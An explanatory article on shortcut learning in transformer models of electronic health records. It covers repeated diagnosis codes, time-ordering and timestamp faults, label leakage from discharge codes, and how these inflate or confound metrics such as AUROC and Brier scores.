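# Shortcut learning from repeated and time-ordered codes in transformer models of electronic health records

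## Health records as sequences, and what counts as a shortcut

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital file that a hospital, clinic or general practice keeps on a patient. Since about 2019, researchers have trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, on these records to predict illness. The model takes a patient's record as a sequence of events, much as a language model takes text as a sequence of words, and estimates the probability of each disease the patient might have next. It can score well by using shortcuts, which are cues that predict the training target but are not the medical patterns its builders wanted it to learn. For example, chronic diagnoses recur at visit after visit, so a model that repeats diagnoses already in the record will often be right. The order of events can also provide a shortcut, because it reflects billing and paperwork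 as well as illness.

### What a record holds

The structured part of a health record is a list of dated entries, excluding doctors' notes and scans. Each entry carries a code, a standard label for a diagnosis, drug, procedure or test. Many diagnosis codes come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). *Enhancing Patient Outcome Prediction Through Deep Learning With Sequential Diagnosis Codes* (Hama, Alsaleh and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 84 studies, reports more than 15,000 distinct ICD-10 codes in MIMIC-IV, a public hospital dataset.

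A visit is one recorded contact with the health system and contains a set of codes. All of a patient's visits, in time order, form that patient's trajectory. Visits may be days or years apart, and trajectories vary widely in length. *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale* (Rajamohan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used ten years of records on 1.29 million patients of NYU Langone Health in New York. The median patient had 21 visits, and the patient with the most had 2,123.

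Take an invented patient with three visits:

| Visit | Codes already in the record | Codes appearing for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | diabetes, hypertension, pneumonia |
| 2 | diabetes, hypertension | heart failure |
| 3 | diabetes, hypertension, heart failure | chronic kidney disease |

The middle column lists recurring codes, which already appear in the patient's earlier visits. The right-hand column lists new onsets, which are conditions appearing in the record for the first time. The disease itself may have begun much earlier. For example, visit 1 lists diabetes, hypertension and pneumonia as new onsets, but few patients would develop all three on the same day.

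Repetition could mislead a model at visit 3, where copying the codes from visit 2 gets three of the four codes right but misses the only new disease. Order could also mislead it, because the code for heart failure comes before the code for kidney disease in this record, but the kidneys may have been failing for years before anyone entered the code.

### From codes to tokens

A transformer works on tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. A diagnosis can become one token, but a blood test comes with a number, so researchers usually sort the values into bins. Rajamohan and colleagues did this for laboratory results and age, and gave each bin its own token. Their vocabulary had 42,337 tokens, and each visit contained about 11.

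A test and its value can be encoded together or separately. *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared a joint encoding, where "glucose, third bin" is a single token, with a factorized one, where "glucose" and "third bin" are separate tokens and all tests share the bin tokens. (A foundation model is trained once on a large body of data and then adapted to many tasks.) With the factorized encoding, the model has to learn from the data that a high bin suggests diabetes after glucose but kidney trouble after creatinine. The joint encoding did slightly better on 73 of 74 prediction tasks.

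The network turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts, and then mixes these embeddings through attention. For each token *i*, a layer computes a query vector *q_i*, and for every token *j*, a key *k_j* and a value *v_j*. The weight that *i* gives to *j* is proportional to exp(*q_i* · *k_j* / √*d*), where *d* is the length of the key vectors and the weights sum to one. The new vector for *i* comes from the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. A layer can put nearly all its weight on a single earlier token and pass its content along, so a transformer can easily learn to copy an old diagnosis. Because a weighted sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, attention by itself carries no information about the order of the tokens, and the model's builder has to supply it.

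Models represent the order and timing of visits in different ways. The early model BEHRT adds three embeddings to the one for the disease: a position, the patient's age, and a marker that alternates between A and B from one visit to the next. All codes from one visit share these three embeddings, so their order within the visit makes no difference. Rajamohan and colleagues also give all tokens from a visit the same position, which is the time since the patient's first visit. They end each visit with a separator token whose position is the time of the next visit, which indicates how far ahead the model has to predict.

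Adding time information to the sequence of events made little difference to performance in the one controlled comparison by Guo and colleagues. Compared with numbering the events, tying positions to the patient's age in days raised AUROC (a measure of ranking, defined below) by an average of 0.003, and adding special tokens for the time between events lowered it by the same amount. But the records came from a children's hospital where the median trajectory in the pretraining data lasted one day, which left little long-range timing for the models to use. Every version of the model also had the order of events, so the comparison doesn't show how much the order itself contributed.

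### Pretraining, and what comes after it

During pretraining, the model learns from the records alone, without disease labels. It predicts part of each record, and the choice of part determines how much repeated codes help.

*BEHRT* (Li, Rao and colleagues, 2019) is an example of masked pretraining, which it adopted from the language model BERT. It used token masking, which chose 15% of the diagnoses at random, replaced eight in ten of those with a blank, swapped one in ten for a random disease and left the rest unchanged. The network had to restore the originals. It can use visits on both sides of a blank, so when diabetes is masked at visit 2 of the invented patient, the network can copy it from visit 1 or 3. The journal version (Li, Rao and colleagues, 2020) trained on nearly 1.6 million patients from British general practices and linked hospitals, each with at least five visits, and used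 only diagnoses, in 301 categories. BEHRT is now dated, but newer models still build on it, including *DT-BEHRT* (2026), which masks codes at the level of the trajectory.

Guo and colleagues pretrained their models with next-token prediction, the method behind GPT-style language models, in which the network predicts each token from the ones before it. This method needs the codes in a sequence, but codes within a visit have no fine order in time, so the model's builder has to impose one.

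Next-visit prediction avoids that by training the model to predict all the codes at the following visit at once, with a separate probability for each token in the vocabulary. Rajamohan and colleagues used this approach, and so did Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues (2026) in a later paper, *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction*, whose model is called RAVEN. Both groups point out the drawback that a model can lower its loss simply by predicting a chronic condition again once it is in the history.

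A pretrained model can be adapted to a task by fine-tuning, which continues the training on labelled examples of that task, such as predicting heart failure within two years. A variant that takes less compute, used by Guo and colleagues, freezes the network and fits a simple classifier to its output vector. Zero-shot use requires no further training. With RAVEN, one places a separator token two or five years ahead and reads off the probability of the codes that define the disease. A next-token model instead has to simulate the patient's future one token at a time. Gao and colleagues simulated 64 futures per patient to estimate risk with their next-token baselines.

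These distinctions matter when judging a model because a shortcut can enter during either pretraining or fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on carefully chosen new cases may still have learned to copy earlier codes during pretraining, or a soundly pretrained model may be fine-tuned on a task that rewards repetition. Diagnosis at the next visit, which can reward repetition, was the most common of the 128 prediction tasks that Hama and colleagues catalogued, at 23%. Their search ended in May 2023, so it misses the current generation of models. They rated 70% of the studies at high risk of bias, and only seven of the 84 had tested whether the model still performed well in other settings.

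### The scores

Five measures recur in this literature.

- Precision is the share of the model's positive predictions that turn out to be correct.
- Recall is the share of actual cases that the model flagged.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly drawn case gets a higher score than a randomly drawn non-case (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect).
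- AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision over all levels of recall; guessing earns a score equal to the share of cases in the data. Average precision is the usual way to compute it.
- The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1, so lower is better.

If we copy the invented patient's visit 2 codes as the forecast for visit 3, precision is 100% and recall is 75%. Recall for new onsets alone is zero.

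When a disease is rare, a model can beat chance on AUROC and still have a very low AUPRC. For pancreatic cancer within two years, RAVEN reached an AUROC of 0.693 and an AUPRC of 0.002, so its ranking is better than chance, but almost everyone near the top of the list is still healthy. The two measures can also favor different models. For dementia within two years, RAVEN had the higher AUROC (0.789 against 0.731 for a masked model that Gao and colleagues fine-tuned for the task), while the fine-tuned model had the higher AUPRC (0.050 against 0.037). A clinic that can only call in the few patients at highest risk should probably care more about AUPRC.

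Li and colleagues computed AUROC and average precision within each patient, across the 301 diseases, then averaged over patients. BEHRT's AUROC of 0.954 at the next visit therefore means that the diseases a patient went on to have nearly always ranked above those the patient did not have. Ranking common diseases above rare ones raises this score, and putting the patient's earlier diagnoses at the top raises it further.

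Li and colleagues also scored BEHRT on first incidences only. Average precision at the next visit fell from 0.462 to 0.216, and AUROC from 0.954 to 0.904. The drop in average precision can't all be attributed to copying, because removing recurring diagnoses leaves fewer correct answers to find, which lowers average precision anyway. The comparison with older models is more informative. BEHRT kept 47% of its average precision on first incidences, while two earlier neural networks, RETAIN and Deepr, kept 28% and 26%. BEHRT therefore did learn something besides repetition, but these results don't show how much of its original score came from repetition.

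### What makes a cue a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account, defining a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on the usual benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a network is trained to tell stars from moons using pictures where the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are always in the other two corners. The network learns to classify by position, so it does well on similar pictures but is reduced to guessing once the shapes move. The paper also describes a model for detecting pneumonia on X-rays that had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal marker on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. The model did badly on scans from new hospitals.

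Repetition fits this definition imperfectly. Clinicians in most places re-enter chronic diagnoses, so a model that copies them should do about as well at the next hospital as at the first, and testing on outside data, the usual remedy, would not reveal the problem. Copying fails when the task changes from predicting which codes the next visit will contain to predicting which new disease the patient will have. An order of events that stems from one hospital's billing routine is more like the metal marker, and testing at another hospital may well expose it.

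Discussions of shortcuts often confuse three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that a correlation exists in the data, which Geirhos and colleagues call a shortcut opportunity. For example, diabetes at visit 2 predicts diabetes at visit 3 whether or not anyone trains a model. The second is that one can recover the information from a trained model, typically by fitting a small classifier, called a probe, to its internal vectors. A probe for past diagnoses will nearly always succeed because the diagnoses were in the input. The third claim, and the one that matters, is that the model relies on the cue, meaning that its prediction changes when the cue does.

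*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) relates a network's choice of features to how well each feature predicts the label and how easily the network can extract it. An old diabetes code is both predictive and easy to extract, so there is reason to expect a model to rely on it, but this still has to be tested. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes information that a network merely represents from information that its later computations use, and recommends removing or altering the information to see whether the output changes.

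Experiments on other medical data support this. *PhysioTRACE* (2026) includes a test on recordings of brain activity that each exist in three versions, one for each choice of reference electrode, so the technical cue varies while the patient and diagnosis stay fixed. When the training data paired one reference with abnormal recordings, the classifier got steadily worse as the test data moved from that pairing to its reverse, which shows that it relied on the reference. In another comparison from the same work, a probe's accuracy at identifying the reference fell from 92% to 36%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, but AUROC changed by less than 0.002, so performance had not noticeably depended on the lost information. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* describes a related procedure that varies how strongly a model encodes a patient attribute such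 as age and checks whether the unfairness of its predictions rises and falls with the encoding. If it doesn't, the encoding is incidental. The procedure can detect a shortcut but does not measure its size.

Even proven reliance on repeated codes is a fault only for some tasks. Repeating "diabetes" is correct if the task is to list the invented patient's current conditions at visit 3, perhaps because somebody forgot to enter one. The same output is useless for forecasting new disease, because the diabetes has been known since visit 1. Gao and colleagues account for this in their forecasting test by excluding every case whose history already contains a code for the disease being predicted. They also exclude cases where the disease first appears within a year of the prediction, partly to guard against label leakage, the presence in the input of information that would not exist at the time of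 prediction.

Diabetes damages the kidneys, so a model that uses the old diabetes code to predict the kidney disease at visit 3 is relying on a real risk factor, as a doctor would. The same code is a shortcut for another target, so it makes little sense to call a cue a shortcut without naming the target.

Whether a signal counts as a shortcut is sometimes debatable. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Li and colleagues, for example, count it among BEHRT's strengths that the model can learn from how care is delivered, such as a sudden rise in the frequency of visits before a new diagnosis. That rise is a good signal for a hospital planning its staffing, but a doubtful one for early detection, since the extra visits may mean that a doctor already suspects the disease.

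## Measuring how much a patient record repeats itself

A code may reappear in a patient's record because the disease has lasted, an insurer requires the code, it was carried over from the last visit by habit or software, or a clinician repeated a test to get a new result. Repeats are easy to count, but they are hard to interpret because the entries look the same whatever the cause.

### Why codes repeat

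Diabetes and hypertension rarely go away, so a clinician who sees the invented patient at visits 2 and 3 has good reason to enter both codes again. These repeats carry a little information because they show that the conditions still affect the patient's care.

Billing rules make some diagnosis codes repeat every year. In the United States, Medicare pays private health plans partly according to risk scores, which estimate from diagnosis codes how much care each patient will need. The government resets every score to zero each January, according to MVP Health Care's *Annual Documentation Reminder* (2026), in which the health plan asks doctors for an "annual recapture" of chronic conditions. *Risk adjustment*, guidance from another insurer, Regence, requires providers to document every existing condition at least once per calendar year and report its code on a claim. CMS, the agency that runs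 Medicare, also requires that the diagnosis come from a face-to-face visit. A diabetes code in the new year may therefore show only that the patient came in and the clinic followed the rules. Billing rules differ between countries, so a model trained on American records may learn a yearly pattern that is absent elsewhere.

Some record systems create repeated entries by design. *EHR problem list clustering for improved topic-space navigation* describes a large Austrian hospital network where each diagnosis coded at each hospital stay creates a new entry on the patient's problem list.

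It is less clear how many repeated codes come from copy-forwarding, which means recording the same diagnosis again by habit or for billing. *Context Clues* (Wornow, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) calls the practice highly prevalent, but the three studies it cites are about doctors' written notes. Pasting yesterday's note into today's differs from entering a code, so those studies don't show how common copy-forwarding is in coded data.

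A second glucose test, however, gives a new result even though it has the same code as the first. Doctors often order a series of tests to see the trend, so deleting the repeats would remove some of the best information in the record.

### The n-gram repetition rate

Wornow and colleagues measure repetition with the n-gram repetition rate. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive items, so a 1-gram is a single event and a 2-gram is a pair of neighbours. For a sequence *x*, the rate is

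RR_n(x) = Σ I[C(u, x) > 1] / |U(x)|

where U(x) is the set of distinct n-grams in the sequence, the sum runs over every n-gram *u* in that set, C(u, x) is the number of times *u* occurs, and I[ ] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. It is the share of distinct n-grams that occur more than once.

Written out in the order of the earlier table, the invented patient's record is diabetes, hypertension, pneumonia; diabetes, hypertension, heart failure; diabetes, hypertension, heart failure, kidney disease. That gives these rates:

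| *n* | Distinct n-grams | Those occurring more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | diabetes; hypertension; heart failure | 60% |
| 2 | 6 | diabetes–hypertension; hypertension–heart failure | 33% |
| 3 | 7 | diabetes–hypertension–heart failure | 14% |
| 4 | 7 | none | 0% |

The formula counts distinct n-grams, so it ignores how often each one repeats. A fourth visit identical to the third would raise the 1-gram rate to 80%, since kidney disease would appear twice, but ten more identical visits would leave it at 80%. The rate also ignores visit boundaries, so two glucose tests during one hospital stay count as a repeat even though neither is a recurring code in the sense used here.

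For *n* of 2 or more, but not for 1-grams, the rate also depends on the order of codes within a visit, which is often arbitrary. Reversing the three codes of visit 2 lowers the invented patient's 2-gram rate from 33% to 12.5% without changing anything about the patient.

### Repetitive records and prediction error

Wornow and colleagues used records from one academic medical center, covering 2.5 million patients for training and another half a million for validation. They compared the validation records with WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and found far more repetition in the health records, especially of 3-grams and 4-grams. This is weak evidence of copy-forwarding, because a hospital that runs the same panel of blood tests every morning would also produce long repeated runs.

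They then used next-token prediction to train 16 models of about 120 million parameters each, covering four architectures at four context lengths each (the number of tokens a model can process at once). GPT and Llama are transformers, and their contexts ranged from 512 to about 4,000 tokens. Mamba and Hyena replace attention with operations that need less computation on long sequences, so their contexts could range from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. The hypothesis was that repeated codes crowd other information out of a short context, so a longer context should help.

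The test was EHRSHOT, a benchmark built from the records of about 7,000 patients. Wornow and colleagues used its 14 yes-or-no tasks:

- Three concern hospital operations: a stay of at least seven days, readmission within 30 days, and transfer to intensive care.
- Five ask whether the next laboratory result will be abnormal, for anemia, low platelets, low sodium, high potassium or low blood sugar.
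- Six ask whether a patient leaving hospital will receive a first diagnosis within a year, of hypertension, high blood lipids, pancreatic cancer, celiac disease, lupus or a heart attack. They exclude patients who already have the diagnosis.

For each task, the researchers froze the network, fitted a logistic regression to its output, and divided the test patients into quartiles by 1-gram repetition rate. They computed the Brier score in each quartile and averaged it over the 14 tasks, weighting each task equally. The table below gives these averages, and its last column gives the difference between the top and bottom quartiles. Lower Brier scores are better. CLMBR-t-base was the best earlier model on the benchmark.

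| Model | Context (tokens) | Least repetitive quartile | Second | Third | Most repetitive quartile | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLMBR-t-base | 512 | 0.0647 | 0.0719 | 0.0751 | 0.0805 | 0.0158 |
| Mamba | 1k | 0.0644 | 0.0737 | 0.0744 | 0.0790 | 0.0146 |
| Mamba | 16k | 0.0605 | 0.0670 | 0.0700 | 0.0746 | 0.0141 |
| Llama | 512 | 0.0640 | 0.0710 | 0.0743 | 0.0792 | 0.0152 |
| Llama | 4k | 0.0627 | 0.0687 | 0.0721 | 0.0770 | 0.0143 |
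| GPT | 512 | 0.0619 | 0.0691 | 0.0710 | 0.0765 | 0.0146 |
| GPT | 4k | 0.0643 | 0.0692 | 0.0711 | 0.0765 | 0.0122 |
| Hyena | 1k | 0.0636 | 0.0681 | 0.0718 | 0.0776 | 0.0140 |
| Hyena | 16k | 0.0733 | 0.0759 | 0.0780 | 0.0822 | 0.0089 |

Every model had a higher error on patients with more repetitive records. For CLMBR-t-base, the error was 24% higher in the most repetitive quartile than in the least repetitive one.

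Longer context lowered the error of Mamba and Llama in all four quartiles, but Wornow and colleagues' conclusion that long-context models are more robust to repetition seems too generous. If repetition did harm mainly by filling the context window, a longer window should help the most repetitive patients most. Mamba's error fell by 0.0044 in the most repetitive quartile and by 0.0039 in the least, but the largest drop (0.0067) was in the second quartile. Llama's results fit the hypothesis slightly better, with a drop of 0.0022 in the most repetitive quartile and 0.0013 in the least. GPT did not improve with longer context. Hyena got worse in every quartile, and the gap between its quartiles narrowed only because its error rose most for the patients who had been easiest to predict.

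The study did the same for irregular timing, measured as the standard deviation of the intervals between a patient's consecutive events. CLMBR-t-base's Brier score was 14% worse in the most irregular quartile (0.0777) than in the most regular (0.0683), although it was better in the third quartile (0.0721) than in the second (0.0741). For Mamba with the 16k context, the score rose from 0.0641 in the most regular quartile to 0.0723 in the most irregular.

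Wornow and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the token that comes next, at each position in 20,000 patients' records. Perplexity tends to fall as an ordinary text goes on, but in the health records it rose almost from the start, even though having more old codes to copy might have been expected to make the next token easier to guess. The researchers suggest that this is because disease gets more varied with age. Another possible reason is that only patients with long records have late tokens, so the later positions describe a different and probably sicker group.

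### Whether repetition causes the errors

Wornow and colleagues write that copy-forwarding harms model performance. However, they compare different patients, and those with repetitive records differ from the rest in other ways that could raise the Brier score.

The most important factor is how often the outcome occurs. Suppose a fraction *p* of a group has the outcome, and a model with no information about individuals assigns everyone the probability *p*. The squared error is (1 − *p*)² for each case and *p*² for each non-case, so the expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). This score is 0.090 in a group with an outcome frequency of 10% and 0.113, or 26% higher, in a group with a frequency of 13%, even though the model is equally uninformative in both. A modest difference in outcome frequency could therefore produce a gap as large as the one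 for CLMBR-t-base.

There is good reason to think such differences exist. Training patients in the study had a mean of 1,364 events and 237 distinct kinds of event, or nearly six events per kind. The medians were 121 and 76, or fewer than two per kind. Repetition is therefore concentrated in long records, and Wornow and colleagues note that the sickest patients typically have the longest records. In *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining*, Placidi, Stibbe and colleagues (2026) found that as records in MIMIC-IV got longer, recorded outcomes became more common and the mix of token types changed. MIMIC-IV comes from a different hospital, but the pattern is probably not unique to it.

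Wornow and colleagues used the Brier score because some quartiles contained only one label, which makes AUROC impossible to compute. Outcome frequency must therefore have differed between quartiles on at least some tasks. The most likely tasks are celiac disease and lupus, which had 13 and 19 positive patients in the test set. Any model that predicts low risk gets a Brier score near zero on a quartile with no cases.

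The direction of the bias is uncertain because *p*(1 − *p*) falls once *p* passes one half. About 69% of the anemia results in the test set were abnormal, so a higher share among sicker patients would lower the score on that task. The study gives label counts for each task but not for each quartile, so the net effect is unknown.

The average over tasks is also a poor measure of performance on diagnosis. If a model always predicted the overall frequency, the same formula applied to the test-set counts shows that four tasks (low platelets, anemia, low sodium and long stays) would contribute 62% of its average Brier score, and the six new-diagnosis tasks together about a quarter.

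A fairer comparison would report 1 − Brier/[*p*(1 − *p*)] within each quartile, which measures the improvement over that uninformed forecast, and would match patients on record length and number of conditions. A better test would delete the repeated diagnoses from a patient's record and run the model again, so that only the repetition changes. The quartile results show that models make larger errors on patients with repetitive records, but until someone runs this test, we don't know whether the repetition causes those errors.

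### How repetition can also raise a score

This finding is compatible with the claim by Gao and colleagues that repetition inflates standard metrics, because the prediction targets differ. A next-visit target includes recurring codes, so a model gets credit for copying them from earlier visits. In *Risk Horizons* (Qu and Färber, 2026), a next-visit model recovered 65% of the diagnoses already in a patient's history but only 8% of the new ones.

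A model can't score well on EHRSHOT's six diagnosis tasks by repeating a diagnosis already in the record, because each task excludes patients once they have the diagnosis. The invented patient has a hypertension code from visit 1, so the hypertension task would exclude this patient from then on. The laboratory tasks fall in between, since a model can do fairly well by predicting that a platelet count that was low yesterday will be low again today. That prediction may be medically sound, but it still relies on persistence. A model that scores low for repetitive patients on EHRSHOT may therefore still be copying earlier codes when it predicts the next visit.

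### What to measure before training

For a next-visit model, the most useful figure is the share of codes in each visit that already appear in the patient's earlier visits, computed separately for each type of code. In the invented record it is five of the seven codes at visits 2 and 3. Qu and Färber report it for 34,775 MIMIC-IV patients with at least two visits:

| Code type | Share already in the patient's history |
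|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 28.2% |
| Procedures | 13.4% |
| Medications | 66.1% |

A single figure for all codes would hide these differences, but the separate figures also depend on how specific each vocabulary's codes are. Qu and Färber grouped drugs so broadly that all insulins share one code. Their medication vocabulary has 246 entries, compared with 25,711 for diagnoses (both counts include parent categories). A switch from one insulin to another therefore counts as a repeat, while a change from chronic heart failure to an acute episode of the same disease can count as new.

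Their diagnosis figure may also be too low because 37% of the diagnosis codes come from ICD-9 and 63% from its successor, ICD-10. If a patient has visits before and after the changeover, the same diabetes can appear under two codes and look like a new onset. It helps to map both versions to a common vocabulary first, then compute the share with full codes and again with broader disease categories. A large difference between the two results means that many apparent new onsets are only changes in how specifically a known disease was coded.

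Another useful check is to copy the last visit's codes as the prediction for the next visit, which requires no training. Qu and Färber did this on eICU, a database of intensive care records from many US hospitals, and scored each method by the share of the next visit's codes that appeared in its top ten predictions. For medications, copying scored 0.249 and a BEHRT-style model scored 0.241, a difference well within the variation between runs. For diagnoses, the model scored clearly higher, at 0.386 against 0.273 for copying.

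Measurements of repetition should weight patients' records the same way training does. A common training method joins all patients' records into one long stream and samples windows from it, which gives patients with long records more influence. In MIMIC-IV, Placidi and colleagues found that the distribution of patients peaks at records of around 100 tokens, while the distribution of tokens peaks at records of around 10,000. Since long records tend to be more repetitive, an average over patients will understate the repetition in the sampled training data. It also helps to tabulate repetition against record length and outcome frequency, so that later comparisons between quartiles can separate the effects of all three.

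None of these counts distinguishes informative repeats from uninformative ones. Wornow and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own metric, noting that a repeated laboratory test in intensive care probably gives a model more information than a repeated code for hypertension. For laboratory tests, one can at least count how often a result falls in a different bin from the previous one. A diagnosis code has no value, so one may have to read a sample of the notes to find out whether a doctor reassessed the condition or merely carried the code over.

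## Checking what the timestamps mean

Counting repeated codes requires only the order of the visits. Finer checks depend on timestamps, which can record when something happened to the patient, when a nurse entered it, when the laboratory released a result, or when a coder prepared the bill. Three faults need separate checks because each permits a different shortcut.

| Fault | How it arises | Shortcut it permits |
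|---|---|---|
| Tied times | All codes from a visit have the same time, so the data export lists them alphabetically or by billing rank | Learning the listing rule, or using the rank as a clue to what mattered during the visit |
| Codes dated too early | Coders assign diagnosis codes after discharge, but the dataset dates them to the admission | Reading the outcome of a stay from the input |
| First dates that come too late | A patient has a disease for months or years before anyone enters its code | Detecting that doctors already suspect the disease, and getting credit for forecasting it |

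### Codes that share a time

A next-token model can learn whatever rule was used to order codes that share a timestamp. If the order is alphabetical, then after "hypertension" the model can rule out every code in that group that comes earlier in the alphabet. This lowers its loss without teaching it anything about illness. A billing order can do more harm, because the coder who ranked the diagnoses already knew how the stay ended.

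In *TWICE*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer of the same name on intensive care records from Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. They put events from the same minute in a fixed clinical order, with observations before treatments and discharge last, and left events of the same kind in alphabetical order. The model ranked the true next token first for 92.6% of bedside measurements but 29.4% of diagnoses. Lyu and colleagues point out that bedside measurements recur on schedules. The alphabetical order may also have made these measurements easier to predict, since many codes must have shared a minute. The test sample held nearly five bedside and laboratory codes for every gap in time.

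### Diagnosis codes assigned after discharge

Ramadan, Liu and colleagues tested how well a hospital stay's own diagnosis codes predict whether the patient dies during that stay (*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, JAMA Network Open, December 2025). They used 422,534 stays by 180,640 patients in MIMIC-IV, and 8,417 of the stays (2.0%) ended in death.

The researchers gave three ordinary classifiers only the ICD codes, without vital signs, laboratory results or drugs. They trained on 70% of the stays, tuned on 10% and tested on 20%, with no patient in both the training and test sets. AUROC on the test set was 0.976 for logistic regression, 0.971 for a random forest and 0.973 for XGBoost (the last two combine many decision trees). These scores were higher than those of published models that used much of the rest of the record.

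The most influential codes would not be in the record early enough to help a doctor. In the logistic regression, a code for brain death multiplied the odds of dying by 113, cardiac arrest by 220, and an encounter for palliative care by 98. The estimate for brain death is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 13 to 948, but the association is almost certainly positive. The random forest relied most on palliative care, and XGBoost on do-not-resuscitate status.

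XGBoost also relied on a code for superficial injury to the cornea, its 17th most important input. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians document such minor problems when a patient is stable, which would make the code a sign of survival. A search for codes that obviously indicate death would miss it.

The experiment does not show how much of the 0.976 came from leakage. Some of the codes, such as a broken leg or diabetes carried over from earlier visits, would have been known on arrival, and the study reports no matching model restricted to those codes. The leading codes suggest that the leaked part is large, but measuring it would require that second model.

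To see how common the practice is, Ramadan and colleagues searched Google Scholar in November 2024 for prediction studies using MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV. They ranked the results by citations per year and screened them until they had 50 studies for each database. Of these 100 studies, 92 predicted an outcome of the current stay, and 37 of those 92 (40.2%) used ICD codes from the same stay as inputs, although both databases carry warnings against doing this. The review did not estimate how much these codes raised each study's score. It also covers only MIMIC, but Ramadan and colleagues suspect that the problem is at least as bad in private datasets, which are usually less well documented.

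### What MIMIC-IV cannot tell you

Model builders can't correct the timing of diagnosis codes in MIMIC-IV, because the database gives the codes no timestamp and keeps no log of revisions. It also lacks the problem list, the running list of diagnoses that clinicians maintain during care. Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026), in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, therefore left these codes out of a model that uses data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict death. They then found a different leak in an earlier version of the model, which had received the total length of the intensive care stay as an input. That length is unknown until the stay ends, and longer stays are associated with higher mortality.

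Some datasets flag whether each diagnosis was present on admission, but the flag doesn't show when the diagnosis was made. Ramadan and colleagues point out that coders assign it after they have coded the diagnosis. It means that the patient arrived with the disease, whether or not anyone knew it at the time. For example, if a patient comes in with unexplained abdominal pain and is found a day later to have appendicitis, the appendicitis counts as present on admission even though the doctors had not diagnosed it on the first evening.

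MIMIC-IV also shifts each patient's dates by a random amount to protect privacy. The only information about the real dates is a three-year period for each patient, which dates a stay only approximately. This makes it hard to check whether a pattern in the codes follows a change in coding rules.

### How a sequence model inherits the leak

Ramadan and colleagues used classifiers that did not represent time. A transformer trained on dated events may be safer, because its builder can cut the sequence at the moment of prediction, but this works only if the dates are right. For example, a model might have to estimate on Tuesday the risk of death for a patient who entered hospital on Monday and will die on Friday.

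1. The following week, a coder reads the notes and assigns codes for pneumonia, cardiac arrest and brain death. The database links them to the stay but stores no time.
2. The data pipeline needs a time to sort by, so it borrows the time of admission. The sequence now has brain death on Monday morning, ahead of the first blood test.
3. During next-token pretraining, the model learns that death often follows this code within days.
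4. For the Tuesday prediction, the pipeline removes everything dated after Tuesday. The brain death code has a Monday date, so it survives the cut. The model can pick it out as easily as an old diagnosis.
5. The test patients go through the same pipeline, so the score on unseen patients rises too. Data from another hospital would not expose the leak either if that hospital's codes received the same treatment.
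6. In live use, Tuesday's record contains no codes for the current stay. The model has lost its best input and had little reason to learn from the blood tests, so it may do worse than a model that never saw the codes.

Developers need to correct the dates before pretraining. If they clean only the fine-tuning data, the model they fine-tune will already have learned from sequences in which the diagnosis came before the evidence for it.

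Whether a discharge code leaks future information depends on when the model makes its prediction. If the model predicts the next visit, the previous visit's codes are usually legitimate input. The common fix is to date codes that have no timestamp to the end of the stay. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) call this the conservative approach in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*. Lyu and colleagues do this in TWICE and supply earlier history from problem-list diagnoses documented before the admission.

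Dating the codes to discharge is still slightly too early, since coders often finish after the patient leaves. This delay hardly matters for a prediction made years afterwards, but a patient who returns within days may arrive before the codes from the first stay exist. Those codes can also change if an insurer disputes the bill.

### When the first date comes too late

When a diagnosis code is first recorded late, a model's predictions can look better than they are, even if nothing in the input comes from the future. Suppose a doctor ordered several kidney tests for the invented patient shortly before visit 3, where the code for kidney disease first appears. A model could predict the code from the orders alone, and the evaluation would count this as a successful forecast even though the doctor already suspected the disease.

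*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) separates this problem from leakage. A test order is in the record at the time of prediction, so it passes a leakage check, but a model that relies on it depends on a clinician's suspicion, which may be absent when a warning would be most useful. The paper's main example is an early version of a sepsis alarm from Epic, a large vendor of record systems. The alarm's AUROC was 0.62 over all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when evaluators excluded predictions made after the first evidence of treatment planning.

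The AUROC of an updated version of the alarm fell much less, from a range of 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90, when evaluators counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Models therefore differ in how much they depend on clinicians' suspicions. Yang and colleagues warn against treating such a drop as the exact contribution of clinical judgment, because the earlier cutoff changes which predictions count and how common the outcome is among them.

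Sepsis develops over hours, while the diagnoses in a long trajectory may go unrecorded for years, partly because coders leave out many conditions altogether. *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes* (Guo, Morse and colleagues, 2024) compared codes with laboratory results for seven conditions, including anemia and acute kidney injury, at a children's hospital in Toronto and at Stanford's hospitals for children and adults. On average, the code was present in only 20% of the hospital stays in which laboratory results met the definition of the condition, and absent in 98% of the stays in which they did not. With so many omissions, a missing code is weak evidence that the patient did not have the condition.

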